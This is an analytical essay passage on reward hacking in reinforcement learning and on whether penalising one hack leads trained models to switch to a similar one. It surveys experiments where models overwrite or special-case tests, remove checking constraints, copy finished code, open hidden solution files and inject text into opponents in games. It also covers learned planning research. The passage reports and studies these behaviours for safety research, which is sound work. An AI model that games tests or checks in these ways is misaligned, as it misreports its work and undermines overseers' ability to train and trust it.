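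That paper also has evidence for the other side. Changing the training objective usually produced models that solved more problems than the base model, even with a very large number of attempts. Their correct solutions were very improbable under the base model, which suggests new abilities, although an unusual writing style would also make a solution improbable. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) estimates that only about a third of the maths and programming studies it covers report an increase in what models can solve with many attempts, while the rest mainly emphasize first-attempt accuracy.

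Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared a 4-billion-parameter base model with its trained version on 120 competition maths problems. Training had raised accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. They had the base model write the solutions, but substituted the trained model's choice wherever the two models preferred different next tokens. This replaced only about 4% of the tokens but raised accuracy to 18.4%, recovering about 90% of the gain from training.

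Some of those choices were surprisingly superficial. Making the base model begin with "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain by itself. But the later choices mattered more, and using the base model's own most likely token at the same points didn't work nearly as well. Strengthening the base model's existing preferences everywhere did not consistently improve results on these problems. So Zhang and colleagues found that training had added a few choices that the base model would not usually have made, within text that was otherwise much like its own.

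The same could be true of a rare hack. Suppose a trick depends on three unusual decisions, each with a probability of 1%, and the rest of the code is routine. The base model produces the trick about once in a million attempts. If something raises each probability to 50%, the model produces it about once in eight. The trick differs from routine code in only three decisions, but if only the finished trick is rewarded, a policy gradient can't reinforce those decisions until all three occur in the same attempt.

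Partial rewards can remove that obstacle. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, based a set of programming problems on an old puzzle game about sorting robots. They invented a new programming language for it, so the solutions could not have been in the pretraining text. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model failed all 128 attempts at every problem, and training with an all-or-nothing reward got nowhere. So they trained in two stages:

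1. They rewarded each program for the share of test cases it passed. The model made some progress and then stalled, with hardly any complete solutions.
2. They switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 steps the success rate stayed below 1%. Then it rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

This is the clearest evidence here that reinforcement learning can produce something the base model effectively couldn't do. The base model failed all 128 attempts at each of 100 test problems, though its true success rate could still be as high as about 1 in 4,000. The real rate was probably much lower, because each training step sampled 768 programs, and at 1 in 4,000 the all-or-nothing run would have found a solution every five or six steps.

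The same pattern appeared in Avida, where the "equals" operation never evolved unless simpler operations were also rewarded. Partial versions of a reward hack can earn reward too. Suppose a new exploit works by disabling ten checks. If the reward is the share of checks passed, disabling one already raises the reward slightly, so training can build up to the full exploit. Partial credit that developers add to help a model learn honest work may therefore also let training find some unfamiliar substitutes.

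## What a penalty does to similar behaviour

So far, the coding example has treated overwriting the tests (A), special-casing the visible tests (B) and honest work as separate options, so that a ban on A leaves the odds of B relative to honest work unchanged. But a network produces all three with the same weights, so a penalty on one can change the probability of the others. This effect, called spillover, gives developers a reason to hope that a trained policy will do better than the planner in Yudkowsky's story.

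### Why similar behaviours move together

Write g_A for the gradient of ln p(A), a list of how strongly each weight affects the log-probability of A, and g_B for the same list for B. Suppose the policy samples A and gets a reward that is d below average. A policy gradient step with learning rate η then changes the weights by −ηd g_A. To a first approximation, the log-probability of B changes by

Δ ln p(B) = −ηd (g_A · g_B).

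The dot product g_A · g_B multiplies the two lists weight by weight and adds up the results. If it is positive, the weight changes that make A more likely also make B more likely on balance, so penalizing A makes B less likely too. If it is zero, B doesn't change, and if it is negative, B becomes more likely. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives a fuller version of this formula for language models, in which the middle factor measures how much the outputs for two prompts depend on the same weights.

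If A and B are both reward hacks, the dot product is probably positive. Both might start with the model giving up on the problem and looking at how the tests work, and a penalty on A makes those first steps less likely. But A also has a lot in common with honest programs, such as ordinary Python syntax, so the penalty makes honest work more likely relative to B only if B has more in common with A than honest work does.

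Penalizing A also affects behaviours that share nothing with it, because probabilities have to add up to 1. Suppose a policy keeps a separate score for each option and converts the scores to probabilities with a softmax. Penalizing A then raises the score of every other option in proportion to its current probability. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect, because it moves probability from unlikely options to likely ones. *SPS* (2026) extends the analysis to whole sequences of tokens, where penalizing unlikely sequences concentrates probability on the most likely one.

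In the coding example, the timing of the ban therefore matters. At the start, the policy makes an honest attempt 90% of the time and uses B 1% of the time, so each penalty on A raises the score of honest work 90 times as much as the score of B. By t = 20, B is 33 times as common as honest work, so the same penalty mostly raises the score of B.

### How much time spillover buys

Suppose developers ban A at t = 20, when the policy overwrites the tests 97.5% of the time, and the penalty lowers A's log-odds (the logarithm of its odds) by 10. The policy then overwrites the tests only about 0.2% of the time. If 30% of this fall in log-odds carries over to B and none to honest work, B's log-odds against honest work fall by 3, which divides the odds by e³, or about 20. B goes from being 33 times as common as honest work to 1.6 times as common.

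The catch is that B still earns 0.7 and an honest attempt still earns 0.3. According to the replicator equation, the odds of B over honest work keep growing as exp(0.4t), so B makes up the twentyfold loss in about 7.5 units of time. The table shows what happens with other amounts of spillover:

| Share of A's fall that B also undergoes | B compared with honest work just after the ban | Time until B overtakes honest work |
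|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33 to 1 | Already ahead |
| 30% | 1.6 to 1 | Already ahead |
| 70% | 1 to 33 | 9 |
| 100% | 1 to 660 | 16 |

Even in the last row, the policy eventually comes to favour B. The penalty applies only when the policy samples A, so it stops lowering B's probability once A has disappeared. B's reward raises that probability every time the policy samples B. A larger penalty gets rid of A faster, but it doesn't prevent B's later rise.

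Spillover can therefore stop B only if the policy stops sampling it or if training ends first. The policy is more likely to stop sampling a substitute that was already rare. If it writes some trick once in 10,000 programs, a run of 51,200 programs would normally include about five examples. If spillover cuts that rate twentyfold, to once in 200,000, the run has only about a 23% chance of including the trick at all. The delay can also help indirectly, by giving the model more time to improve at honest work.

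### Learning the rule behind the bans

Stuart Armstrong, an alignment researcher, proposed deliberately using something like spillover. In *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, he imagines a cleaning robot that rushes through its work and knocks over a white vase. Its designers add a patch, "don't break any white vases". The robot then breaks a blue vase, so they ban that too, and they keep adding patches as it breaks vases of other colours. Armstrong suggests giving the robot the list of patches as examples and having it learn what they are all meant to prevent. He points out that some learning is necessary anyway, because even a ban on breaking white vases has to apply in every location and in all lighting.

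Armstrong hoped this might extend much further. An AI might work out that it shouldn't imprison small children from patches such as "don't vacuum the cat", "don't use bleach on paintings" and "don't obey human orders when the human is drunk". He left open whether any set of examples could be rich enough for this, and whether the AI would learn to manipulate the human instead. He later said in the comments that he no longer really agreed with the post.

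One commenter argued that neural networks should learn the general rule easily. Gradient descent tends to find simple functions before complicated ones, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of forbidden colours. A network that has learned a smooth estimate of penalties will also predict a penalty for an action that closely resembles a penalised one.

Another commenter replied that this works only when the rule the designers want is the simpler one. If humans reward the AI by pressing a button, the simplest rule that fits the data may be that reward comes from the button, and an AI that learned this rule would try to get the button pressed. Similarly, for a coding model, "don't cheat" may be no simpler than "don't edit the test file", which is easier to state in terms of what the model can observe.

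Bans that take the form of penalties in reinforcement learning raise a further difficulty. Armstrong's robot sees the patches and has to guess how far they extend, whereas a policy also gets a reward each time it tries something the patches missed. If it breaks a blue vase and earns full reward for finishing quickly, that reward is direct evidence against a general rule against breaking vases. A preference for simple rules may make the policy avoid blue vases at first, but training then removes this avoidance.

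### A penalty on a whole class of hacks

A benchmark published in December 2025 shows how well a penalty can work when it leaves no gap. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medium and hard LeetCode problems. In the prompt, they told the model that a function called run_tests() would evaluate its program, but not that it could replace that function with its own. A program earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for correct formatting.

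Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack 0.09% of the time. In every run without a safeguard, it found the loophole within about 80 to 100 steps. By the end of training, it hacked 79% of the time, and in another 14% of cases it solved the problem correctly but also replaced the test function.

The researchers then compared two uses of a perfectly accurate detector:

- **Penalty.** They took 3 points from every hack, which left it with the 0.5 for formatting. Hacking stayed near 0%.
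- **Screening.** They excluded hacks from the updates, so that training neither rewarded nor discouraged them. Hacking rose to 0.9%.

In both cases, the model solved at least as many problems as one trained without the loophole.

The small rise in full hacks under screening is an example of spillover increasing the unwanted behaviour. Screening removed only programs that failed the real tests, so correct programs that also replaced the test function still earned full reward and became more common. Full hacks, which also replace the function, slowly became more common too. The penalty prevented this by directly making hacks less likely.

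The essay *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* describes a similar result from supervised fine-tuning. Researchers told a model that it could special-case incorrect tests, then removed every answer in which it did so. They trained a model on the remaining answers, without the permission in the prompt, and it hacked far more often than it had before. The essay attributes this to the reasoning in the honest answers, which can contain an impulse to hack that training strengthens along with the answer.

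The Qwen researchers also tested less accurate penalties by deliberately flipping some of the detector's labels. With 90% accuracy, one of three runs learned to hack, and the average hacking rate was 15%. The arithmetic explains why. Nine hacks in ten lost the 3 points and kept 0.5, while the tenth got the full 3.5. The average was

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8,

whereas a wrong but honest program earned only 0.5. GRPO compares answers to the same problem, so on problems that the model couldn't solve, hacking was still the better-paid option. The penalty would have to exceed 3/0.9, or about 3.3 points, to reverse this. The researchers suggest 4 points, which would bring the average hack down to −0.1, but they warn that a larger penalty also does more damage when the detector flags an honest program by mistake.

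A detector that read the network's internal activations was right only 80% of the time during training, yet the penalty based on it held the hacking rate at 0%. The researchers suggest that the detector may have picked up early signs of hacking. If so, the penalty would have fallen on steps that many hacks share, where spillover should be strongest. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, found more generally that penalties tied to an imperfect detector can teach a policy either honesty or evasion, depending on how much the policy explores, how accurate the detector is and how strong the KL penalty is.

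The models had several ways of replacing the test function, such as leaving it empty or printing results without checking them. The accurate penalty covered all of them, because it applied to any program that passed only its own tests. This is like banning every drug at once in the original argument, so the near-0% result doesn't show what happens when developers ban one hack but miss similar ones.

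### Closed leaks and small penalties

Developers of larger agents have seen the same problem outside purpose-built benchmarks. In *MACO-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained 27-billion-parameter Qwen models on several types of office and programming work. In one type, CodeWorld, the model has to add features to existing software. In an early run, the model often copied a finished version of the code that it found in its environment. It did this in 12.33% of all attempts and 42.84% of those that earned a reward.

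Zhang and colleagues deleted the copies they had identified, including old versions in the project's history, build files and duplicate source folders, and protected the test files. This could have been a good test of the argument at a realistic scale, but they don't report how often the model hacked afterwards. Deleting the copies also differs from penalizing the model for using them. A model that looks for a copy and finds nothing loses some time, but it can still solve the problem and earn full reward, so training may do little to discourage the search.

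A second problem in the same project shows how a penalty can be too small. In the office tasks, the model had to call software tools in a fixed format, and a lenient grader hardly punished calls with the wrong format. One attempt earned the maximum reward although the system had rejected 90 of its calls. Within a few steps, malformed calls appeared in every attempt and the reward collapsed. The team went through three repairs, each time restarting from an earlier checkpoint:

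1. It subtracted 0.1 from the reward for each malformed call, but never took the reward below zero. Performance deteriorated again about 75 steps later.
2. It halved the length of the model's responses and cut the number of turns from 150 to 50. The reward collapsed again.
3. It ended the attempt with zero reward at the first malformed call. Training then stayed stable for the remaining 100 steps.

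The floor at zero may have been part of the problem with the first repair. After ten malformed calls, an attempt's reward had already reached zero, so further malformed calls carried no extra penalty. Each repair kept the earlier ones, so it is hard to say how much the last would have achieved alone. The model returned to the original behaviour rather than to a substitute. So when a hack comes back after a penalty, it is worth checking whether the penalty ever outweighed the reward gained from the hack.

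### A ban on one hack out of several

The most direct test of a partial ban comes from Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. They used the arithmetic game from Khalifa and colleagues' experiments, in which the model returns both its solution and the function that checks it. They started with Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on the same o4-mini answers, including the few that cheated. The model could cheat in three main ways:

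- **Trivial tests.** It replaced the checking function with one that always passes. Before reinforcement learning, it did this 2.0% of the time.
- **Constraint removal.** It deleted the part of the function that stops the player from using a number more than once (1.6%).
- **Problem substitution.** It changed the numbers it was given and solved an easier problem (0.8%).

Without any safeguard, training made trivial tests the most common response by far. Ward and colleagues then penalized only trivial tests. The model completely stopped using them, but it learned to remove the constraint in about 26% of its answers. The size of the penalty made little difference. A developer whose detector recognized only trivial tests would have concluded that the model no longer cheated.

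This is what the nearest unblocked strategy argument predicts. The substitute changes the same function as the forbidden hack and earns the same reward. It was also the most common of the remaining hacks before training, so the result can't show whether similarity or probability determined which hack replaced the forbidden one. Any spillover from the penalty didn't stop constraint removal from becoming 16 times as common.

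The ban fairly clearly caused the switch. In another set of runs, Ward and colleagues left the reward for trivial tests in place. The model used them in up to 38% of its answers during training, and the other hacks never became common. They argue that an unlisted hack has less of an advantage when the model already has one that earns reward. The same thing happens to B in the coding example.

But the model didn't always switch to constraint removal. An honest solution earned just as much, so the hack probably earned more only on problems that the model couldn't solve. Constraint removal also requires some arithmetic, since the player still has to reach the target.

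Ward and colleagues found the same pattern in six toy tasks with a much smaller model. In one, the model answers simple questions, such as what colour a banana is, and earns a small bonus for including "indeed", "actually", "exactly" or "quite". When they penalized the last three, the model learned to include "indeed" consistently. This is close to Armstrong's vases, because a rule against all four words would have been just as simple as a rule against three, but the model would have lost its bonus by following it.

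These experiments show that a partial ban can produce a close substitute for the banned behaviour in a trained policy. They don't show how often this happens, because Ward and colleagues deliberately chose tasks and detectors for which penalties fail in this way.

### Whether the lesson carries over to other tasks

Khalifa and colleagues found that penalizing one kind of cheating also reduced another. They penalized all file tampering in the arithmetic game, then tested Qwen2.5-7B on ordinary programming problems, where cheating means hard-coding answers. With the strongest penalty, the share of passing programs that cheated fell from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on LeetCode problems.

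Some of this may be cheating that the model never learned, since its cheating rate on HumanEval was only 3% before any training on the game. Training that rewarded tampering raised that rate, and training that penalized tampering raised it less, though the penalized model still cheated about five times as often as the original model.

The penalties were also surprisingly mild. Even under the strongest one, a hack earned a reward of 0.25, while an honest failure earned nothing. This was enough because an honest success earned 1 and the model often succeeded. In the Qwen3-4B benchmark, honest successes were much rarer, so a hack that earned slightly more than a failure could spread.

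Ward and colleagues ran similar tests on their own models, with a less encouraging result. The table shows how often each model used particular tricks on programming problems after training on the arithmetic game:

| Problems and trick | Before reinforcement learning | Trained without a penalty | Trained with a penalty on trivial tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, trivial tests | 0.5% | 26.3% | 0.5% |
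| HumanEval, hard-coded answers | 0.8% | 2.7% | 3.0% |
| LeetCode, trivial tests | 0.0% | 19.2% | 0.4% |
| LeetCode, hard-coded answers | 8.8% | 31.2% | 28.8% |

The ban on trivial tests carried over almost perfectly to trivial tests in new tasks. It had no clear effect on hard-coding, which on LeetCode remained more than three times as common as before training. (The figure of 28.8% is an average of three runs that varied a lot, so a moderate effect in either direction is possible.)

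The results may differ because the two teams used different models and counted cheating differently, but the scope of the penalty may also matter. In Khalifa and colleagues' experiment, the penalty covered every way of cheating at the game, so the model had no incentive to keep cheating. In the experiment by Ward and colleagues, the model lost one hack but still earned rewards from another. Training may therefore have kept strengthening whatever the hacks have in common, which would make hard-coding more likely. If this is right, a partial ban leads the model to use a substitute hack in the original task, and rewarding that substitute sustains a general tendency to cheat in other tasks. Training the same model on the game under each kind of ban would test this.

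Ward and colleagues' paper, which mainly proposes an alternative to penalties, provides independent evidence that different hacks share weights. They add two sets of new weights to the model and leave the rewards unchanged. When the detector flags a hack, training updates only one set, which they delete after training. In the arithmetic game, this reduced cheating of all types from 4.7% before reinforcement learning to 1.6%, although the detector recognized only trivial tests.

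Before they deleted those weights, the model hard-coded answers to 30.8% of the LeetCode problems. It couldn't have practised this in the arithmetic game, which has no hidden tests to distinguish a hard-coded answer from a real one. After they deleted the weights, the rate fell to 7.6%, slightly below its level before training. Rewarding one hack had therefore strengthened another, mostly through weights that they could remove. But when they tried five ways of making the prompts look less like those in the game, the model cheated noticeably more than before training in only one of them.

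## Trained policies that plan when they act

A trained policy can also be a planner, because the network that implements it could itself search by generating options, predicting their results and choosing among them. The exploration objection, that training cannot reinforce a substitute the policy never tries, relies on the assumption that training is the only search.

### Search in training and search at run time

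Training searches over policies by adjusting the weights a little at a time over many attempts, and its results last. Run-time search covers the actions or plans available to the policy in one situation. It can finish within a single attempt and doesn't change the weights.

To test for run-time search, you can freeze the weights, close a route the policy normally uses, and see whether it takes another sensible route. A policy that relies on learned habits will keep trying the closed route or do something useless. The test only works if the closure is unlike anything in training, because otherwise the policy could have learned the detour as a habit too.

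The policy also has to detect that a strategy has been blocked. A coding agent that tries to overwrite locked test files gets an error message. But if developers instead penalize overwriting in the training reward, the agent's input doesn't change, because a policy doesn't usually observe its reward. So, unlike Yudkowsky's planner, a trained agent that plans would keep overwriting the tests until training changed its weights.

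### A puzzle-solving network that finds detours

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level impossible. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that learned the game by reinforcement learning, without a built-in model of the game or a planning procedure. They counted it as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them. They checked this in three steps:

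1. They trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to predict from the network's activations which way it would later push a box off each square. These did far better than classifiers that saw only the board.
2. They used the probes to watch plans form. Routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and some routes that would have made the level unsolvable were replaced by longer ones.
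3. They edited the activations to make the network plan a needlessly long route. With edits to the last layer, the player walked the long way in 98.8% of cases and pushed a box the long way in 80.6%. Random edits of similar size achieved 27.8% and 4.1%.

The network also did better with more time to compute. In some levels, the obvious first push blocked a corridor that the player needed later. To solve at least half of these levels, the network needed no delay when the corridor was two squares long, but it had to stand still for two steps when the corridor was ten squares long and for three when it was 14.

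Bush and colleagues also ran the closed-route test. Partway through a level, they added a wall across the route the network was planning to use, a change that never happened in training. In all five examples they show, the plan changed to a detour within a few steps. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the plan changed in only three of five examples. They suggest that the network may treat some routes as complete and stop searching. These are illustrations from handmade levels, so they don't show how reliably the network replans.

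If coding agents share this asymmetry, a ban on one trick could trigger the search for a substitute, because an agent would be unlikely to search for another trick while the first still worked.

It was unclear at first whether such a network compares plans. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) distinguished having a plan from searching, which requires generating several plans, evaluating them and choosing the best. They trained a similar network and could predict its box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. But they found no sign that it assigned values to competing plans and concluded, with low confidence, that it did not search in this sense.

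Later work on the same network found something closer to search. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the algorithm from the weights:

- Certain activations mark the squares that a box will cross and the direction it will take.
- The weights extend these paths one square at a time.
- Obstacles produce negative activations, which spread back along a path and erase it, so that another path can replace it.
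- Where two paths conflict, the more strongly activated one suppresses the other.

This explains how a network can respond to a closed route without any learning. The same components appeared in four other separately trained networks.

However, the network doesn't score paths by the training reward. Training deducted 0.1 points for each move, but the path activations don't include that deduction. The network usually takes the shorter path only because shorter paths connect first. This supports the view, in the dispute about raspberries and blueberries, that a trained planner chooses by its own learned evaluation, which can differ from the reward. A new penalty therefore affects its choices only to the extent that training changes that evaluation.

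This network is unusually well suited to Sokoban because its memory has the same grid layout as the board. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a network with a different design and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but they say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

### Look-ahead in chess, and when habit overrides it

The first evidence of this type from a strong game-playing system came from Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with an explicit search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search. They used about 22,500 puzzles that it solved and a weaker network did not. In each puzzle, they replaced the activations at one square with those from a slightly different position. When they did this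 at the square where the player's second move would land, the odds of the correct first move fell by enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. A probe could also predict that second move from the network's activations with 92% accuracy.

The network looks ahead, at least along the best line of play, but the experiments don't show that it compares several lines. Its developers trained it to imitate the results of the engine's explicit search, so the network is weaker evidence than the Sokoban results that trial and error alone can produce a planner.

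Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that the same network sometimes works out the right move and then plays a different one. They examined which move it would have chosen if its computation had stopped at each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, the correct move ranked first at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. Look-ahead appeared to work normally there, but 87.3% of the puzzles involved a sacrifice, and the later layers increasingly favoured safe moves. When they steered the network against this tendency, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

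This matters for premise 5 of the argument, that a system will adopt a substitute once it has found one. A policy could find a way around a ban and not use it, because training has given it a strong habit of caution. It could also find an honest solution but still hack the task.

### Planned rhymes in language models

A language model writes one token at a time, so it isn't obvious that it looks ahead. Researchers at Anthropic studied how their model Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a second line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". They had guessed that it wrote word by word without much forethought. The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

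The guess was wrong. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) recounts that activations representing "rabbit" were already present at the end of the first line. When the researchers suppressed them, the model instead wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", changing the middle of the line as well as the ending.

This resembles a nearest unblocked strategy on a very small scale. When the researchers blocked one word, the model, without any further training, used another that served the same purpose and changed the words leading up to it.

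Follow-up work from 2026 disagrees about how common such planning is. Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They could change both the rhyme and the words leading up to it by adding a suitable vector to the activations near the end of the first line. They concluded that such planning is universal and appears even in the smallest models they tested.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, reached a more cautious conclusion. They count a model as planning only if it internally represents a future word, and that representation both causes it to write the word and shapes the words before it. In one test, a model should continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an", because the next word is "accountant". Of five Qwen-3 models, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, got "an" right more than 80% of the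 time. When writing couplets, even the large models seldom planned far ahead.

Ma and Rui (2026) help explain the disagreement in *Where's the Plan?*. In the largest model of each of three families, they could read information about the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. But replacing those activations redirected the rhyme in only one model, Gemma-3-27B, where it worked up to 63% of the time. The others, including one with 70 billion parameters, kept relying on the last word of the first line. Changing the activations at that word would alter the rhyme even in a model that had prepared nothing in advance. However, Maar and colleagues also found that the words in between made the rhyme more likely, which is harder to explain if a model only looks back at that word.

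These experiments cover what a model does without writing out its reasoning. Planning a few words ahead is much simpler than devising a new exploit.

### Searching in written reasoning

Language models can plan much further ahead in writing. A reasoning model can propose an approach, work through what would happen, reject it and propose another before it acts. *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning* (2026) treats this as depth-first search. In its written reasoning, the model chooses a sequence of skills, works out the state they would lead to and continues from there, trying other sequences until it finds a valid plan. An agent with tools can also try an approach, read the error message and try something else, without having to predict the result.

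This is search over plans at run time, with the pretrained model supplying the candidates. Familiar tricks are still likely to come up first. But the model can be far more likely to come up with a given trick at some point during an attempt than to write it straight away.

In the coding example, the base model writes the rare trick, C, once in a million attempts. But an agent might find that the test files are locked, read how the tests run, and start to suggest other approaches. With that information in its context, each suggestion might have a 2% chance of being C. The chance of C coming up at least once in 50 suggestions would then be 64%.

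Feedback helps even more when a trick has several parts, such as three unusual decisions that each have a probability of 1%. If the agent can tell when it gets one decision right, and can keep that part while it works on the next, it needs about 100 tries for each decision, or 300 in total, instead of about a million. Partial rewards in training can have a similar effect, but an agent that reads error messages doesn't need its developers to provide such rewards.

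This happens only if the agent looks for alternatives. EleutherAI's fine-tuned Qwen model, for example, could find exploits when asked but rarely used them.

### Cheating at text games

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* measured how often models take such opportunities. Roth and colleagues gave models text versions of games such as Wordle, with a simulated file system in which they had planted ways to cheat. In single-player games, the model could open a hidden file containing the solution or exploit a bug in the game's code. In Wordle, the bug made the game accept words that were too short and fill in the missing letters correctly. In two-player games, the model could read its opponent's instructions or insert text into what the opponent saw. Software recorded each hack, so the results didn't depend on a judge's opinion.

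The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 Codex, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen 3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5. In two of these experiments, the models played Wordle, Tower of Hanoi and a sliding-tile puzzle, with both the hidden file and the bug available.

- **Difficulty.** The researchers made the games harder by allowing fewer guesses, adding disks or shuffling the tiles more. For most models and games, hacking rose steadily with difficulty.
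- **Instructions.** They compared prompts that gave only the rules, prompts that told the model to follow them, and prompts that explicitly forbade hacking. Hacking fell at each step in all five models but never disappeared. Telling a model that its existence depended on winning made little difference, and Claude and Gemini actually hacked less under that kind of pressure.

The difficulty result is a version of the closed-route test. Allowing fewer guesses partly closes the honest route, and the models then hack more with the same weights. Wu and Tang found that hacking returned sooner when honest rewards were scarce, but their models were learning throughout, whereas these models could switch to hacking without any change to their weights.

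However, this is a switch from honest play to a hack, while the nearest unblocked strategy argument is about switching from a forbidden hack to a similar one. The instruction experiment doesn't show whether models did this, because the strictest prompts forbade hacking in general and the reported rate combines both hacks. A more direct test would forbid only opening the hidden file and compare how often models exploited the bug with and without that instruction.

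An instruction also differs from a training penalty. A model can take an instruction into account immediately, whereas a penalty changes the model's weights and may also make hacks similar to the penalized one less likely. The amount of hacking that survived the instructions therefore doesn't tell us how much would survive a penalty.

A larger comparison of 12 models suggests that willingness to use one hack is a poor guide to the others. The table shows how often five of them used each hack at least once in a series of three games:

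| Model | Hidden solution | Bug | Reading opponent's instructions | Inserting text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 28% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 8% | 34.3% | 31.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.3% | 32% | 25.7% | 0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 10% | 28% | 60% | 5.7% |

A developer who tested GPT-5.4 only with hidden solution files would have concluded that it didn't cheat. But some of these cases may be innocent, because opening a solution file counts as a hack even if the model was only exploring, and a model can trigger a bug by mistake. The prompts used for this comparison also didn't specify which files the model was allowed to open.

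Accidents are less likely to explain the results of the experiment with memory, in which models that had hacked once almost always did so again. Three of the models played 20 series of ten Wordle games each. The other two never hacked in this set-up. Some runs may have been more prone to hacking from the start, which would make the effect of an earlier hack look larger than it is. Still, within a single session, the record of an earlier success seems to have much the same effect as reinforcement.

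### When one attempt is enough

A policy that searches like this may find and use a substitute in a single attempt. In the coding example, a training run will probably never contain C if the model doesn't search. If run-time search makes C appear in 5% of attempts, a batch of 256 attempts contains about 13 examples, and training can start to reinforce C straight away.

The substitution can also happen after training has finished. Suppose a company finds that its coding agent overwrites test files, and locks them. An agent that acts from habit will fail until someone retrains it, but one that plans may be special-casing the tests by the end of the same session, even if it never did so in training. Evaluations run while the files were unlocked could easily miss this.

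A penalty in training works more slowly, because it has to change how the policy evaluates its options. If the policy has learned only that overwriting tests is bad, its next search may well settle on special-casing them, but if it has learned a broader aversion to cheating, it may think of special-casing and reject it. Run-time planning therefore makes premise 4, that the system will find a substitute, much easier to satisfy, but whether premise 5 holds still depends on what the policy learned from the penalty.

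## Whether a trained agent searches for gaps in its own prohibitions

Suppose a coding agent makes plans, and training has taught it not to overwrite test files. When it meets a problem it can't solve, it might just have one fewer option, or it might treat the aversion as an obstacle and look for another way to make the tests pass. Alignment researchers disagree about which to expect, mostly because they disagree about what kind of mind training produces.

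Yudkowsky's planner automatically ends up in the gaps in its prohibitions because it takes whichever option scores best. Alex Turner, who gave the example of the raspberries and the blueberry, thinks trained agents need not work like this. In his view, an agent's values influence how it plans, but they aren't a score it tries to maximize. He thinks the nearest unblocked strategy is a problem for agents built to satisfy an evaluator.

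### Two children

Turner imagines a mother whose son has been goofing off at school. She could make him care about working hard and behaving well, or about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work and good behaviour. Turner calls the results value-child and evaluation-child.

At first both boys study. But evaluation-child chooses his plans by consulting a mental model of his mother, and as he gets smarter he notices its quirks. She has a crush on his gym teacher, so she slightly overrates plans that involve being near the teacher, and he starts to work less and spend more time around the gym. He later discovers that if he writes certain scribbles on a blackboard and tilts his head 63 degrees to the left, his model of her returns a rating of ten million instead of the usual eight or nine. Since he wants only high ratings, he has no reason to avoid this plan.

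Value-child has no use for the scribbles. When his friends start talking about a video game before school, he predicts that he will daydream about it in maths and learn less, so he makes an excuse and walks away. He also evaluates plans, but he doesn't want to fool his own evaluation because he would then work less hard.

The difference is in what the agent is trying to do, not in how developers trained it. Developers can score an agent's behaviour in training without producing an agent that cares about scores. Similarly, someone can think of five ways to spend the day with his brother and pick the one that sounds most fun without being an evaluation-child, whose sole aim in life is to find the plan he would rate as the most fun.

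Turner's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Training gives a network many influences on its decisions, each active in some situations. A liking for candy, for example, might include an impulse to grab candy on sight and a tendency to plan a trip to get some when hungry.
2. These influences don't have to be exact. Someone who lost one of the thousands of impulses behind their liking for candy would still like candy.
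3. Errors in an evaluation become disastrous when something searches very widely for the plan that the evaluation rates highest.
4. An agent that can think about its own thinking also decides what to think about next, and its values influence that decision.
5. Such an agent can predict that looking for plans that fool its values would get it less of what it values, so it avoids looking for them.
6. It will therefore make occasional mistakes, but it won't systematically exploit the errors in its own values.

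By the same reasoning, Turner rejects Christiano's approval-directed agents when they can choose among a wide range of actions, because they aim at their overseer's rating. He is about 95% confident that nobody will train an evaluator that is secure against an agent trying to exploit it. On this point he is closer to Yudkowsky than to Christiano.

The argument is plausible for exploits that work by tricking the agent into misapplying its own values. But a ban on overwriting tests mostly leaves a different kind of gap. Suppose rewards have given an agent a strong tendency to get tests to pass, and penalties have given it an aversion to editing test files. The agent can special-case the tests without being tricked, because its aversion never covered that. It could have the kind of values Turner describes and still do this. His argument helps only if training has produced something like value-child's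 interest in hard work, such as an interest in writing programs that really solve the problem.

In the discussion of Turner's posts, a critic made the related complaint that Turner compares a child with the right values to a child with a flawed evaluator. The critic argued that a child with slightly wrong values would also do things his mother doesn't want. A defender of Turner replied that value-child needs only the right values, whereas evaluation-child needs both the right aim and an evaluator he can't fool. The critic answered that you can't instil the right values without judging behaviour accurately in training, so both methods depend on good evaluation. The defender eventually agreed that value-child's advantage wasn't obvious, but still thought value-child was more promising.

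Turner answers part of this well by pointing out that trainers have to judge only what the agent does in training, which is much less than everything a smart agent could think of. But this also means they never judge a substitute that the agent first tries after training.

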